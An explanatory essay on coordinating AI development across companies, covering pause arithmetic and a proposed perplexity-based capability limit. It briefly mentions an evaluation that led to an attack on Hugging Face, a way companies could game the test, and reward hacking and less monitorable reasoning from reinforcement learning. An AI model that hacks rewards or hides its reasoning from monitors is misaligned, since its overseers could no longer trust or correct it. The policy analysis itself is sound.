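A company's promise covers only that company, even if it is kept perfectly. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing severe harm in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer stops work, the chance falls to 7.8%. If all five carry on but adopt measures that halve their own risk, it falls to 4.9%. A modest measure that every company adopts can therefore reduce the overall risk more than a drastic one that only one company adopts.

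Restraint by one company could do even less than this, because its customers, investors and researchers might move to rivals, who would then progress faster. If the company that stops is the most careful one, the remaining companies are on average more dangerous.

A company that pauses does prevent harm from its own experiments. If OpenAI had not run that evaluation, no rival would have carried out the attack on Hugging Face in its place. Pausing alone is much less effective against dangers that arise once any developer reaches a certain level of ability, such as cheap and expert hacking. A pause by the leading company delays these dangers at most until the next company catches up, which may take only a few months.

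The first pause showed how rivals may react. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. That could have been fair, since the two companies had different faults to fix. But by late September, according to Condon, the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown. Each may be willing to slow down only if the other does too.

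Shah and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are "only half of the picture" and that effective governance has to complement them. Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable for them to stop there, because Google can point out such problems but isn't in a position to solve them. Speeding up governance is one of the two things Shah would consider doing if he had to change careers.

### Limits for several developers at once

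On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

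For such a limit to work, companies have to measure ability in the same way. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a passage has three words, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum that no developer may go below without adequate safeguards.

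Pretraining directly trains a model to predict text, so a developer can track perplexity during a run and stop before it reaches the limit. Perplexity also usually falls smoothly as computing power grows, whereas the success rate on a task with many steps can rise suddenly. Companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen, and account for differences in how the models divide text into pieces.

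Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, so the disagreement was mainly about the measure. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

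A company could game the test by secretly mixing its model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a very large vocabulary. The probabilities in the example would roughly halve, and the perplexity would rise from 4 to about 8. But the model would still rank every possible word in the same order, and the company could restore its full ability after the test by removing the random guesses. An inspector with access to the model might catch this particular trick, but someone who saw only the reported figure would not.

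Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is more worrying, because an honest company would face the same incentive. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way. Reinforcement learning also encourages reward hacking and can make written reasoning harder to monitor. The limit might therefore slow the safer part of development and speed up the more dangerous part.

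Developers could combine perplexity with tests of hacking, research and long tasks, and with a cap on the computing power they use for reinforcement learning. The combination would be harder to game but would take longer to negotiate, and each company would have reason to favour the tests on which its own models looked weakest. Even a perfect measure would show only that a model had reached a limit. Somebody would still have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, which is the same problem developers face with their safety cases.

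The limits would also need to cover developers that don't want them. OpenAI plans to work on voluntary standards with other frontier developers, with or without government support, and to argue for compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop. Competition law may complicate the voluntary standards, because authorities tend to be suspicious when rivals agree to hold back products. Governments could remove that obstacle and make the limits compulsory, but the American government has shown little interest in doing so. In September, Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there.
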